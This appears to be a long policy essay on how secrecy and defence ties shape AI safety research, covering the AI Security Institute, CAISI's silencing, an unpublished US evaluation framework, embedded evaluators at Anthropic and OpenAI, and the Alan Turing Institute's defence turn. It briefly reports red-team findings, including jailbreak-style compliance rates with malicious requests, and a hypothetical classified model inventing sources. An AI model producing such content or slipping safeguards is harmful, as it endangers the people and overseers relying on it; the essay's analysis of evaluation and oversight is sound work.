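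The AI Security Institute is fairly open about where its published research stops. *Our Research Agenda* warns that the institute can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. The agenda omits details of research on "dual-use science", such as biology that could help to make either medicines or weapons. It does describe more than 80 automated tests of hacking ability, and the methods for measuring whether models comply with criminal requests.

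Some of this secrecy is clearly justified. The institute's red team got one chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax, which outsiders don't need to read. But the institute also shares some research only with certain companies and government agencies, and an outsider can't tell whether a particular result stayed private because it was dangerous or because it was awkward. The institute can't regulate companies, so it relies on their goodwill for access to their models. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be a senior AI official at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. His background shows how close safety research and intelligence work are, but it isn't evidence about what the institute chooses to publish.

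Even the institute's testers do not receive information on how companies train their leading models. They can see that a model behaves badly but may have to guess why.

Companies' system cards provide some independent evidence of the institute's work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or its findings may have stayed private.

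CAISI used to publish substantial evaluations. In 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Outsiders could rerun the public benchmarks but not the private ones, some of which CAISI built with other federal agencies.

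Politics affected the choice of subject even then. The Trump administration's AI plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates". The measurements may be sound, but a research body told to study a rival country's products has less freedom to choose its questions than one that can also decide to publish an unflattering study of its own country's products.

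In 2026 CAISI also lost much of its freedom to publish. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. On May 5 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). A few days later CAISI deleted the announcement at the White House's request. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report.

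CAISI kept testing models internally. The White House told it to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings with other agencies, according to Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, published by CNN in August. In November CAISI was still not publishing its research and had no permanent director. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación.

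None of these reports describes a formal decision to classify CAISI's assessments. Officials could silence a civilian research body by telling it to stop, so its researchers couldn't rely on the rules on what the government may classify or on the right to challenge a classification. They could still see evidence that hardly anyone else could, but they couldn't tell the public what it showed.

Some people think closer ties with the White House could help CAISI, which has only about 30 staff, get more money and attention. There is also a good case for a government evaluator with access to secrets. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that outsiders would struggle to test whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. A tester has to know the secret to recognise it in an answer. But the government could publish how often a model leaked secrets without revealing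 them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also invited in private evaluators, but the companies can limit what those evaluators see. None of these evaluators can fully replace a government body that knows the relevant secrets and is free to publish.

### The unpublished rules of August 2026

The executive order signed on June 2, 2026, before CAISI's silence, created a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. On August 4 the White House discussed the resulting framework with invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among them. The White House planned to show the framework's details only to companies that took part.

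Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the government classifies both the benchmarking of models' hacking abilities and the threshold above which a model comes under the White House's framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The order does not classify the framework as a whole, but a White House official told Axios that this was no reason to broadcast it.

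Keeping test questions secret is easy to defend, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on the test while keeping its abilities. A list of the hacking skills that worry the government might also help an attacker. It is much less clear how publishing the procedure for reporting results, or the names of the "trusted partners" who will get early access to models, would cause harm. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that even some allied governments might not know whether they qualified.

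Secrecy could affect safety researchers' work well beyond military contracts. Suppose Brackley, the invented lab, submits an ordinary commercial model and learns that it is above the threshold. The government might let Brackley's two cleared safety researchers see which tests the model failed. The other 28 would know only the result, and would have to reduce a hazard without being told what it was. If the two cleared researchers thought the test was badly designed, they could probably complain to the government but not publish their reasons. The framework was also expected to set confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which might bind researchers who never see anything classified.

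Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are good or even relevant.

Outsiders can read the executive order and test a model once it is on sale. If a company postpones a release, they can't tell whether the model failed a test, the government asked for more time or the company wasn't ready. They also don't know which tests a model passed when it is released on time.

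## Who oversees both sides, and what if the same people work on both?

The directors of an AI company can normally ask about anything the company does, but classified work is an exception. They can see how the military uses the company's model only if they have a clearance and a need to know. Even then, if something goes wrong, they can't tell the safety researchers on the unclassified side what happened.

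At least one overseer has to know about both sides, as the Johns Hopkins trustees who oversee the Applied Physics Laboratory do. Suppose Brackley, the invented lab, plans to release a new public model in June, and in May the classified copy starts citing sources that don't exist in its intelligence summaries. Both come from the same base model, so the fault probably matters for the release. If each side had its own director, the one overseeing the open side would approve the release without knowing about the fault, and the one overseeing the classified side would know about it but have no say. A director who knows about both sides may have to vote against the release without telling the other directors why.

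### How a concern can fail to reach the board

Suppose Ruth, one of Brackley's two cleared safety researchers, notices that the classified copy drops words like "possibly" when it summarises Secret reports, so an informant's guess reads like a fact. She wants the board to know. Her concern can stop at any of these points:

1. Ruth has to see the summaries in the first place. If the contract asks her only to install updates, she has no need to know what the summaries contain.
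2. She has to write the problem down. The weakness may be classified, so her note stays on the guarded floor until the Pentagon decides.
3. Her boss, the head of safety, has no clearance. She can give the details only to the cleared manager who runs the contract, and that manager may prefer to settle the matter quietly with the customer.
4. The chief executive, who also has to get the contract renewed, may think the fault too small for the board.
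5. The one cleared director on the board's safety committee may not have a need to know about faulty summaries.
6. That director can give the committee's two uncleared members only a vague warning, and they can't judge whether it justifies a confrontation with a large customer.
7. If the full board does demand a correction, the Pentagon still controls whether and when the corrected model goes onto its network.

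The concern could stall even if nobody behaves badly. Ruth could also take it to the Pentagon's inspector general, who can hear classified complaints, but the Pentagon is the customer, and the inspector general might never contact Brackley's board.

Brackley could remove some of these obstacles before it signs by having safety monitoring and the board's safety review written into the contract. It could also agree with the Pentagon on an unclassified severity scale, so the director could at least tell the others that the problem rates four out of five.

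### Directors, reservists and advisers

Much depends on the few people who can see both sides, and AI companies have often chosen people with military or intelligence backgrounds.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for cyberwarfare, joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee in June 2024. OpenAI (2024) had set up the committee a few weeks earlier to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI expected Nakasone to help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", and that the committee replaced a safety team that had broken up after several of its leaders quit. The committee's first members included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who left it that September. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon,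 became its chair that month, and the committee gained the power to delay a model's release.

In spring 2026, while Nakasone was still a director, the journalist Jack Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract to provide "AI platform training" to Cyber Command, which Nakasone used to lead. The contract was worth about 75% more than the Pentagon had committed under its better-known agreement with OpenAI, which had a $200 million ceiling. OpenAI did not answer Poulson's question about whether it had done anything to address a real or perceived conflict of interest.

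Nothing public shows that Nakasone helped to win the contract or even discussed it, and $3.5 million is a tiny sum for OpenAI. His military career seems more likely than this contract to affect his judgement. As a former head of Cyber Command, he may find a military request reasonable when another director would question it. When he joined the board, he was also the founding director of a national defence institute, according to Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024).

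In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new Army Reserve unit, Detachment 201, to advise it part-time on technology. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil (then OpenAI's chief product officer) and Bob McGrew (OpenAI's former research chief). OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon's AI office the same month. Unlike a retired general, Weil had superiors in the military, which was OpenAI's customer, while his job at OpenAI was to decide what its products should do.

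In August 2025 Anthropic set up a looser arrangement, an advisory council on national security and the public sector. Its members included former senators and former senior Pentagon and intelligence officials, and it has no vote. Six months later Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use, so the council does not seem to have made the company obedient. Nobody outside knows what its members advised, though.

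There is a good argument for having such people. A director who had run the NSA would know at once whether the missing "possibly" that concerned Ruth was a nuisance or could get someone killed. A former general can also call a serving one and expect a reply. A director who has spent thirty years in software may not know what to ask, and officials could more easily reassure them with a confident briefing.

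The argument against directors with military ties is that their loyalties come from the same place as their experience. Recusal, the obvious remedy, would require them to leave the room while the others decide. If Nakasone did this whenever OpenAI's board discussed Cyber Command, the board would lose its best-informed member on the subject. A better remedy is to ensure that a director with military ties is never the only one cleared to see the evidence. At Brackley, a second cleared director without such ties would do more for the safety team than a strict recusal rule.

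### What the conflict-of-interest rules leave out

US government contracts often contain rules on organisational conflicts of interest, which arise when an institution's different roles could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. Carnegie Mellon University's *Organizational Conflict of Interest* (2016) describes three types. An organisation may have seen information that rival bidders haven't (unequal access to information). It may be assessing its own products or a direct competitor's (impaired objectivity). Or it may have helped write the requirements for work it then bids for (biased ground rules).

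Suppose a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon helps DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, write a call for proposals. If anyone else at the university then applies, the university may have to disclose a conflict of interest, even if the two have never met. Possible remedies include recusal, keeping data confidential and having an independent party review the work.

These rules would apply to some of what AI companies do for the Pentagon. A lab that advises officials on their AI plans and then sells them the models might have biased the ground rules. If Brackley's safety team assessed Brackley's own model for the Pentagon, the team's objectivity might be impaired.

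However, the rules mostly protect the government and rival bidders. The stated purpose of the Carnegie Mellon policy is research guided only by "the objective results of the scientific method", but the policy covers conflicts only in government-sponsored research. Suppose Brackley's safety team, which gets a third of its budget from the defence contract, quietly drops a self-funded study of how its model behaves in military planning to please the Pentagon. This wouldn't count as a conflict under the policy, because the Pentagon hasn't received biased advice and no competitor has lost a bid.

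The rules for individuals have a similar gap. A federal criminal statute bars government officers, including reservists on duty, from taking part in official matters that affect their own financial interests. This protects the Army from a reservist who might steer a purchase towards the company where he is an executive, but it doesn't stop him from arguing for what the Army wants when he returns to the company.

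Even the organisational rules may not apply to the AI deals of July 2025, because those were other transaction agreements. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that the safeguards in such agreements are whatever the two sides negotiate. An AI company and the Pentagon could agree on conflict-of-interest terms, but neither has an obvious reason to add ones that protect the company's open research.

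### Google's drone-swarm review

Companies can also set up their own bodies to review contracts. Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, even though its entry had been among the successful ones. It withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg and described in its report for The Straits Times. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing".

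This is probably the clearest public example of an ethics review changing what an AI company did for the military. The evidence is still fairly thin, because the records show that the withdrawal came after the review but not that the review caused it. Google may really have been short of engineers. But a company rarely enters a $100 million contest and does well before finding that it lacks the engineers for it, so the review likely had some influence.

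The official explanation, a shortage of staff, also limited what the review could achieve. If Google had announced that the project failed an ethics review, employees could have cited that decision when a similar project came up. The staffing explanation sets no such precedent, so a sales team can propose another drone project once Google has hired more people.

The contest was easier to review than most classified work would be. Reviewers could tell from the prize description what the drones were for, and Google could leave before any military unit depended on its software. If Google supplies a general model through an API on a classified network, reviewers have no single project to assess, and the military can find new uses for the model long after the review ends.

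### Can the embedded assessors look at classified deployments?

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that outside safety evaluators would work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Neither company's announced terms mention classified deployments, and several would keep evaluators away from them.

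Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Anything an analyst types into Claude on a military network is presumably customer data, and Anthropic can't see it either, so employee-level access wouldn't help METR much there.

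OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says their first assessments concentrate on models during training and inside the company. These assessments don't cover faults that first appear in military use. They might cover the training of a special military model, but METR's alignment assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and OpenAI chooses which models Apollo sees.

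The companies couldn't give these assessors access to classified work on their own authority, because each assessor must have a clearance and a need to know.

METR's experience suggests that classification would make outside review harder. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can remove confidential information from METR's reports. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the cuts and list important evidence it could not discuss. If the government had classified the evidence, METR would have needed the government's permission as well as Anthropic's, and might not have been able to describe what was missing.

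As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

An assessor could still help someone like Ruth without seeing anything classified. She could say in unclassified terms that she had raised a safety concern and her managers had ignored it. But at OpenAI she would have trouble doing this privately. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation.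 OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Staff may be cautious for another reason. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. All three criticised the new terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

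Some outsiders want a public body to do this work instead. Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* calls on legislators to create independent technical reviewers with clearances and the authority to check that safeguards work in classified deployments. These reviewers could see what METR can't, but they would still depend on the government for their clearances. To keep the Pentagon from blocking their findings, a legislature would have to give them the right to report to it directly.

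### Turner's framework

Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind over the company's Pentagon deal, designed a way to pass concerns from the classified side to people without clearances. His *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026) requires that a human exercise proper control over each decision to use force, and that the company's AI not turn bulk data into profiles of people who aren't already under investigation.

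A review body of seven people would check contracts against these standards. At least four would come from AI research or development, two from the teams that deal with government customers, and one from another field, such as the law of war. Two or three would have Top Secret clearances. Turner leaves the majority uncleared so that secrecy rules can't stop every member from speaking out.

The cleared members would examine a classified deployment and write an unclassified summary for the uncleared members, with a verdict and enough reasoning to show how serious any problem was. If the uncleared members found the summary inadequate, they could send in a second cleared reviewer, possibly from outside the company. All seven members would then vote. Contracts that might involve targeting or profiling would wait up to ten business days for this review, extendable once by ten more.

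With one exception, the body could only advise. The chief scientist or chief executive could proceed with a contract that the body had found non-compliant, but would have to explain why in writing. A yearly report to all employees in the relevant AI units would state how often this had happened. (The exception is the monitoring equipment itself, which nobody could remove or weaken without the body's approval.)

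Several of these provisions would help Ruth. She could take a classified concern straight to a cleared member of the body, without going through the manager who runs the contract, and the company would have to protect her from retaliation. Any employee working on a covered deployment could ask for its status. If the status showed that leaders had overruled a finding against the deployment, the company could not require the employee to keep working on it. An uncleared engineer could therefore refuse such work without learning any secrets or proving that it was dangerous.

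But Ruth's worry might fall outside the framework, which concerns force and profiling. A model that makes intelligence reports sound too certain may involve neither, unless someone uses the reports to choose targets or profile people. Sending a disputed finding to a board committee also requires six of the seven votes, or five if it concerns the use of force, and the committee doesn't have to act. Turner writes that he included this provision partly as something to concede in negotiations.

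The framework's legal weak point is its claim that the government can't classify the summaries because they are the company's own professional judgements. Employees of private companies must also carry over classification markings, and even saying only that a system lacks proper human control could reveal a weakness in a particular weapon. Turner partly anticipates this by having the company pay for an outside lawyer if officials object to a summary. If the lawyer found a credible legal risk, the member would no longer have a duty to report. The concern would then go no further than the cleared member, though the yearly report would count the reviews that classification had limited.

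The Pentagon would almost certainly have rejected the terms in Turner's framework. The company would have to keep the technical ability to cut off a user within 72 hours, and where the Pentagon demanded all lawful uses, it would insist on seeing the legal memoranda behind them. Turner lists this objection among the questions he expects in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), and he himself expected that Pentagon officials "wouldn't want terms at all". Tillipman recounts that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Hegseth also told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

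The objection is much weaker against the internal half of the framework. Google doesn't need the Pentagon's permission to appoint seven reviewers, tell employees how often leaders overrule the reviewers, or let people move off a project that has failed a review. By Turner's account, Google never evaluated the proposal, so its leaders didn't find out which parts they could have kept. Without the Pentagon's cooperation, the reviewers could still examine the unclassified terms of each contract, but even those with security clearances might lack the "need to know" required to learn how the military was using the model.

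## What happened when Britain's national AI institute was told to put defence first?

Turner's reviewers would have examined contracts one at a time. A funder can also try to redirect a whole research organisation, as the British government did in July 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and told it to make defence and national security its priority. The institute already ran its defence research as a separate programme from its work on health, the environment and the ethics of AI, but this gave the civil research very little protection.

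### A charity with its own defence programme

David Cameron's government set up the institute in 2015, and AI became part of its remit two years later. The institute is a registered charity, and its founding universities originally had a great deal of power over it. An expert panel described this arrangement in the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that pays the institute's core grant. Under the founding agreement every trustee had a veto, so one university's trustee could in principle have blocked a large expansion of defence research.

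The institute's defence and security programme began in 2017. In September 2019 the institute added an applied research centre to it, with £3.5 million in initial funding. According to the University of Southampton's *Alan Turing Institute launches new defence and national security applied research centre* (2019), the centre was meant to produce usable outputs, such as software code and demonstrators, and to reduce the risks of a technology before anyone sold or adopted it.

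MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, revealed on August 31, 2022 that it too was a partner. The partnership was already under way, though the announcement gave no starting date. MI5 said it went public because it wanted to work more closely with the institute and its academics. Before then, a researcher could have joined the institute with no public way to learn that MI5 was involved.

The institute's other partners included the communications intelligence agency GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Some of the resulting work was public. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which the institute launched in 2022, published research on topics like disinformation in the war in Ukraine.

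### Who did the defence work?

University researchers who became Turing fellows kept their main post at their university and often worked at the institute part-time, according to *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), a critical essay. Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine Works in Progress, wrote in UnHerd (2025) that the defence team, by contrast, was "ringfenced from the rest of the institute", drew on people from outside universities and worked directly with the security agencies. The government also placed some of its own defence and security staff inside the institute.

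Neither the institute nor its partners appear to have published a list of the posts that need a clearance, or a rule on who approves classified projects. Anyone who handled MI5's data would almost certainly have needed a clearance, but an author who studied disinformation from public sources might not have. The EPSRC panel heard concerns that the institute had no single function for approving its work and checking its quality.

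The defence ministry helped judge the institute as well as using it. Two of the panel's six external members, not counting the chair, came from its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their presence doesn't seem to have silenced the panel on defence, because its report warns of a possible tension between defence partnerships and responsible innovation. The report also calls for a register of interests and a statement of how the institute would manage conflicts of interest in every role.

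The panel's main demand was new governance, which it made a condition of further funding. It thought the vetoes slowed decisions and gave the founding universities too much weight, especially as they no longer contributed to core funding. It wanted a broader board with no vetoes, so that the institute would be independent and impartial. By March 2024 the chief executive, Jean Innes, reported that the institute had rewritten its constitutional documents to meet the panel's requirements.

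This was a sensible reform, but it had a drawback that nobody seems to have discussed at the time. If the universities lost their vetoes, as the panel wanted, they lost their strongest means of resisting a change of mission about 16 months before a minister demanded one. The panel had worried more about universities and companies bending the institute to their interests than about the government doing so.

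### The cuts that came before the letter

The institute was in trouble well before Kyle wrote to it. At the end of 2024, 93 members of staff signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in its leadership, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. In March 2025 Innes told the Financial Times that the institute would focus on a few practical problems. In April the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said that only 22 of its 104 projects would continue.

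These cuts followed from the institute's own strategy, *Turing 2.0*, published in 2023. The strategy replaced a wide range of research with three "grand challenges": defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health. Defence was therefore already one of the institute's three stated priorities.

Kyle's letter of July 2025, quoted at some length in Villegas (2025), *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*, went much further. Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent, but argued that its reliance on public funding made it "imperative" to deliver value for money. He wanted an executive team with a suitable background to lead the transition. The government would put more defence and security staff inside the institute and supply "refreshed high-quality research problems". Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security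 following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes Kyle's view that non-defence work "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus.

The financial terms also favoured defence. Kyle promised to maintain the institute's research funding from national security and defence budgets for three years. He said the institute should continue to get the funding it needed to carry out its reforms, but that the government could review its longer-term funding, including for civil programmes, as early as 2026. According to the BBC, future investment would depend on the institute delivering the vision in the letter.

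### The institute's reply

Staff complained to the Charity Commission in August. By then the institute had told about 50 of its more than 400 employees that their jobs were at risk, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). An earlier anonymous complaint had gone to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that oversees EPSRC. UKRI passed it to the institute's own whistleblowing team, saying the institute was an independent legal entity. The institute said an independent investigation had found no cause for concern. Although UKRI treated the institute's independence as a reason not to look into the complaint itself, a minister had already asked for new executives.

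On August 14, Chalmers predicted in UnHerd that Kyle would probably fail. Ministers did not appoint the institute's chair or chief executive, and a 2017 law barred them from interfering in research councils' funding decisions once they had approved UKRI's overall strategy. EPSRC wanted to avoid even appearing to respond to political pressure. Chalmers, who supported more defence research, reported that the institute's leaders had told staff they did not plan to change its focus.

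The institute published its reply to Kyle the next day. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that Innes and the chair, Douglas Gurr, called it the institute's "duty" to help protect the country at a time of national need, and agreed to "step up" its defence work. They also promised closer ties with defence and security at board level. According to The Stack, a senior group of government officials and institute staff had already begun to choose areas of work.

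Innes and Gurr still kept a place for health and the environment, provided the work supported the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. Gurr told staff that defence should not be the "sole focus", according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*. Whistleblowers called the management's response "performative". They spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, so staff evidently had little freedom in practice to object without penalty.

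Chalmers may have been right on every legal point, but Kyle didn't need formal power over the institute, because its leaders gave way when he wrote to them.

### The civil projects close

Innes announced her resignation on September 4, while staff were still protesting about job losses and cancelled projects. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) quotes her as saying that the transformation was nearly finished and it was the right time for new leadership. Kyle moved to another department the same month, but the government kept his policy. Lord Vallance, a minister, told Parliament that the government was working with UKRI and the institute to deliver the secretary of state's vision (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). UKRI was supposed to keep ministers at a distance from funding decisions, yet Vallance described it as helping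 to carry out a minister's plans.

In October the institute announced a new research programme. Its first defence mission was to protect energy, transport and other essential services from cyberattacks. The board also commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore in the Royal Air Force, to advise it on how to support the government's ambitions in defence and intelligence. Crawford would work with a group of defence and security experts, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand*.

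Computer Weekly reported that the institute had by then closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that didn't fit its new direction. That total doesn't show how many projects were cut short, because it may include some that finished on schedule and others that are still running at universities.

The total also doesn't measure the effect of Kyle's letter, because Girolami's figures in April already implied that 82 projects would not continue, slightly more than the 78 the institute later reported. Most of these projects were probably going to end anyway, unless ministers had been pressing the institute privately since the spring. The letter had more influence on what replaced them, because the institute said it would reinvest in its new priorities.

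At the end of October a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would prevent the new cyber-defence programme from affecting funding for non-defence AI research. In her November answer, also on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd said that health and the environment were still among the three grand challenges. She did not offer to protect their funding, and she welcomed the chair's commitment to "doubling down" on defence.

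### The UKRI review and a new chief executive

UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, published at the start of April 2026, acknowledges "clear evidence of scientific excellence", but the reviewers were not satisfied with the institute's strategic alignment or value for money. They recommended a single mission "with national resilience, security and defence at its core", whereas in 2023 the EPSRC panel had supported three grand challenges of apparently equal rank. The new wording could still allow other research, but only if the institute can connect it to that mission.

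The review also recommended "reinstating external scientific advice and scrutiny", which implies that the institute had stopped getting them. The institute had outside advisers in 2023, when the EPSRC panel interviewed members of three advisory groups, including one for science and innovation. The best-known outside adviser during the change of direction was a retired air force officer. Scientific advisers could have told the trustees which civil projects no university would take over, and whether the proposed defence research was any good.

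Restoring this advice would help the quality of the research more than its independence. The advisers could say that a cyber-defence project was badly designed or that a health project deserved to survive. But the same review settles the mission they would advise on, and UKRI's published summary gives them no power to change it.

Shortly before the review appeared, Gurr left the institute to chair the competition regulator (Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*). George Williamson became chief executive in 2026. He had run the government unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies, according to *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026). The institute therefore got the kind of leader Kyle had asked for. In October Williamson said the institute's main focus would be "national resilience", including protecting critical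 systems and detecting disinformation by foreign states.

Resilience is a broad term. Williamson regards climate change as part of national security and also wants the institute to work on weather forecasting and agriculture, according to UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*. He hopes to build small language models that Britain owns, after the United States temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June. In the same month as the interview, the institute advertised for a senior scientist to work on such models, in a directorate called Fundamental Research. The advert, in The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results*, lists the institute's main areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research. It omits health, which had been one of three grand challenges, though one job advert is weak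 evidence that health research has ended.

A climate scientist at the institute might therefore keep both their job and their subject, as long as the project is useful for national resilience. This is better than being made redundant, but the scientist still loses some freedom, because they now have to justify their choice of question in terms somebody else has set.

By the end of November 2026, a review had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). This is good news for the institute's survival, because value for money was the government's original complaint. The finding has little bearing on whether researchers there have more or less freedom than in 2024.

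### What became of the safety and ethics research?

The institute used to be one of the British government's main sources of advice on using AI responsibly. A dozen government departments were using its 2019 guide to AI ethics by the time of the EPSRC review, and in 2020 it helped to produce widely cited guidance on explaining decisions made with AI. The defence programme also used this expertise. MI5's 2022 announcement mentioned applying AI ethics to defence and security projects.

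The security-related parts of this research have done best. Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) lists AI security among the subjects on which the institute planned to work more closely with the defence community. Research on protecting a model from hackers fits the new mission more easily than research on whether the government should use the model at all.

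Other areas of work did worse. Chalmers said the institute had cut projects on online safety and health inequality. After Innes resigned, Gurr and other leaders allegedly told staff that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). If this second-hand account is accurate, the leaders were using ministers' lack of interest as a reason to doubt the subject's future, even though ministers hadn't formally banned anything.

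The institute does not seem to have published a full account of what happened to its ethics researchers, so some may still be doing similar work there or at universities. It doesn't seem to be prioritising research on the most extreme risks from AI. Williamson told The Guardian that he had not seen convincing evidence for the probabilities of human extinction quoted by some people in the industry. The separate AI Security Institute is to get another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), but it is part of the government, and the Turing's ethics researchers had been able to advise ministers from outside government.

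The EPSRC panel had wanted the institute to routinely build its ethical findings into all its research. A shift towards defence makes this more important, since mistakes in a military system can kill people. The shift also makes this harder if the people who produced those findings have left.

### Was the government entitled to do this?

The government's case begins with its funding of the institute. Most of the institute's £45 million income in the year to March 2024 came from the government, and EPSRC had awarded it another £100 million over five years. A spokesperson for Kyle's former department told Times Higher Education that it was "fair that we have some kind of input" into an institute so reliant on public money. Governments often decide to spend more on cancer research or less on space, and few people think this violates academic freedom.

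There was also plenty of evidence that the institute needed to change. The EPSRC panel could not work out from the institute's documents how it had used its core grant, and auditors found that staff filled in timesheets inconsistently. Some researchers told the panel that a single university could have done much of the institute's work. Chalmers thought the institute had been slow to see the importance of large language models. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted to dismantle and rebuild it, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). Even the whistleblowers agreed with Kyle that the institute needed new leaders.

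Critics thought the government had used these failings to justify the wrong change. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, accepted that the institute should do some defence work but objected to making defence nearly its only business, which he called "a perversion" of its original mission. He wanted a body that could give ministers "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI. Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, warned that the narrower focus could exclude many researchers.

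The evidence of poor management supports intervention, but it is little reason to put defence first. Bad timesheets call for better accounting, and an institute can waste money on defence as easily as on health. The government's separate argument for defence was that AI was becoming more important militarily and Britain was slow to adopt it. But the government could also have paid for a new defence institute and left this one's mission alone.

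Kyle could reasonably ask for more defence research in return for public money. His requests about executives, embedded staff and the reorientation of non-defence work are harder to justify, because they interfered with the institute's governance and with research that others might have been funding. The episode damaged researchers' freedom to choose their questions and, to some extent, their freedom to object. Nothing public suggests that the government suppressed a finding or stopped anyone from publishing.

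### Why the separate programme didn't protect the rest

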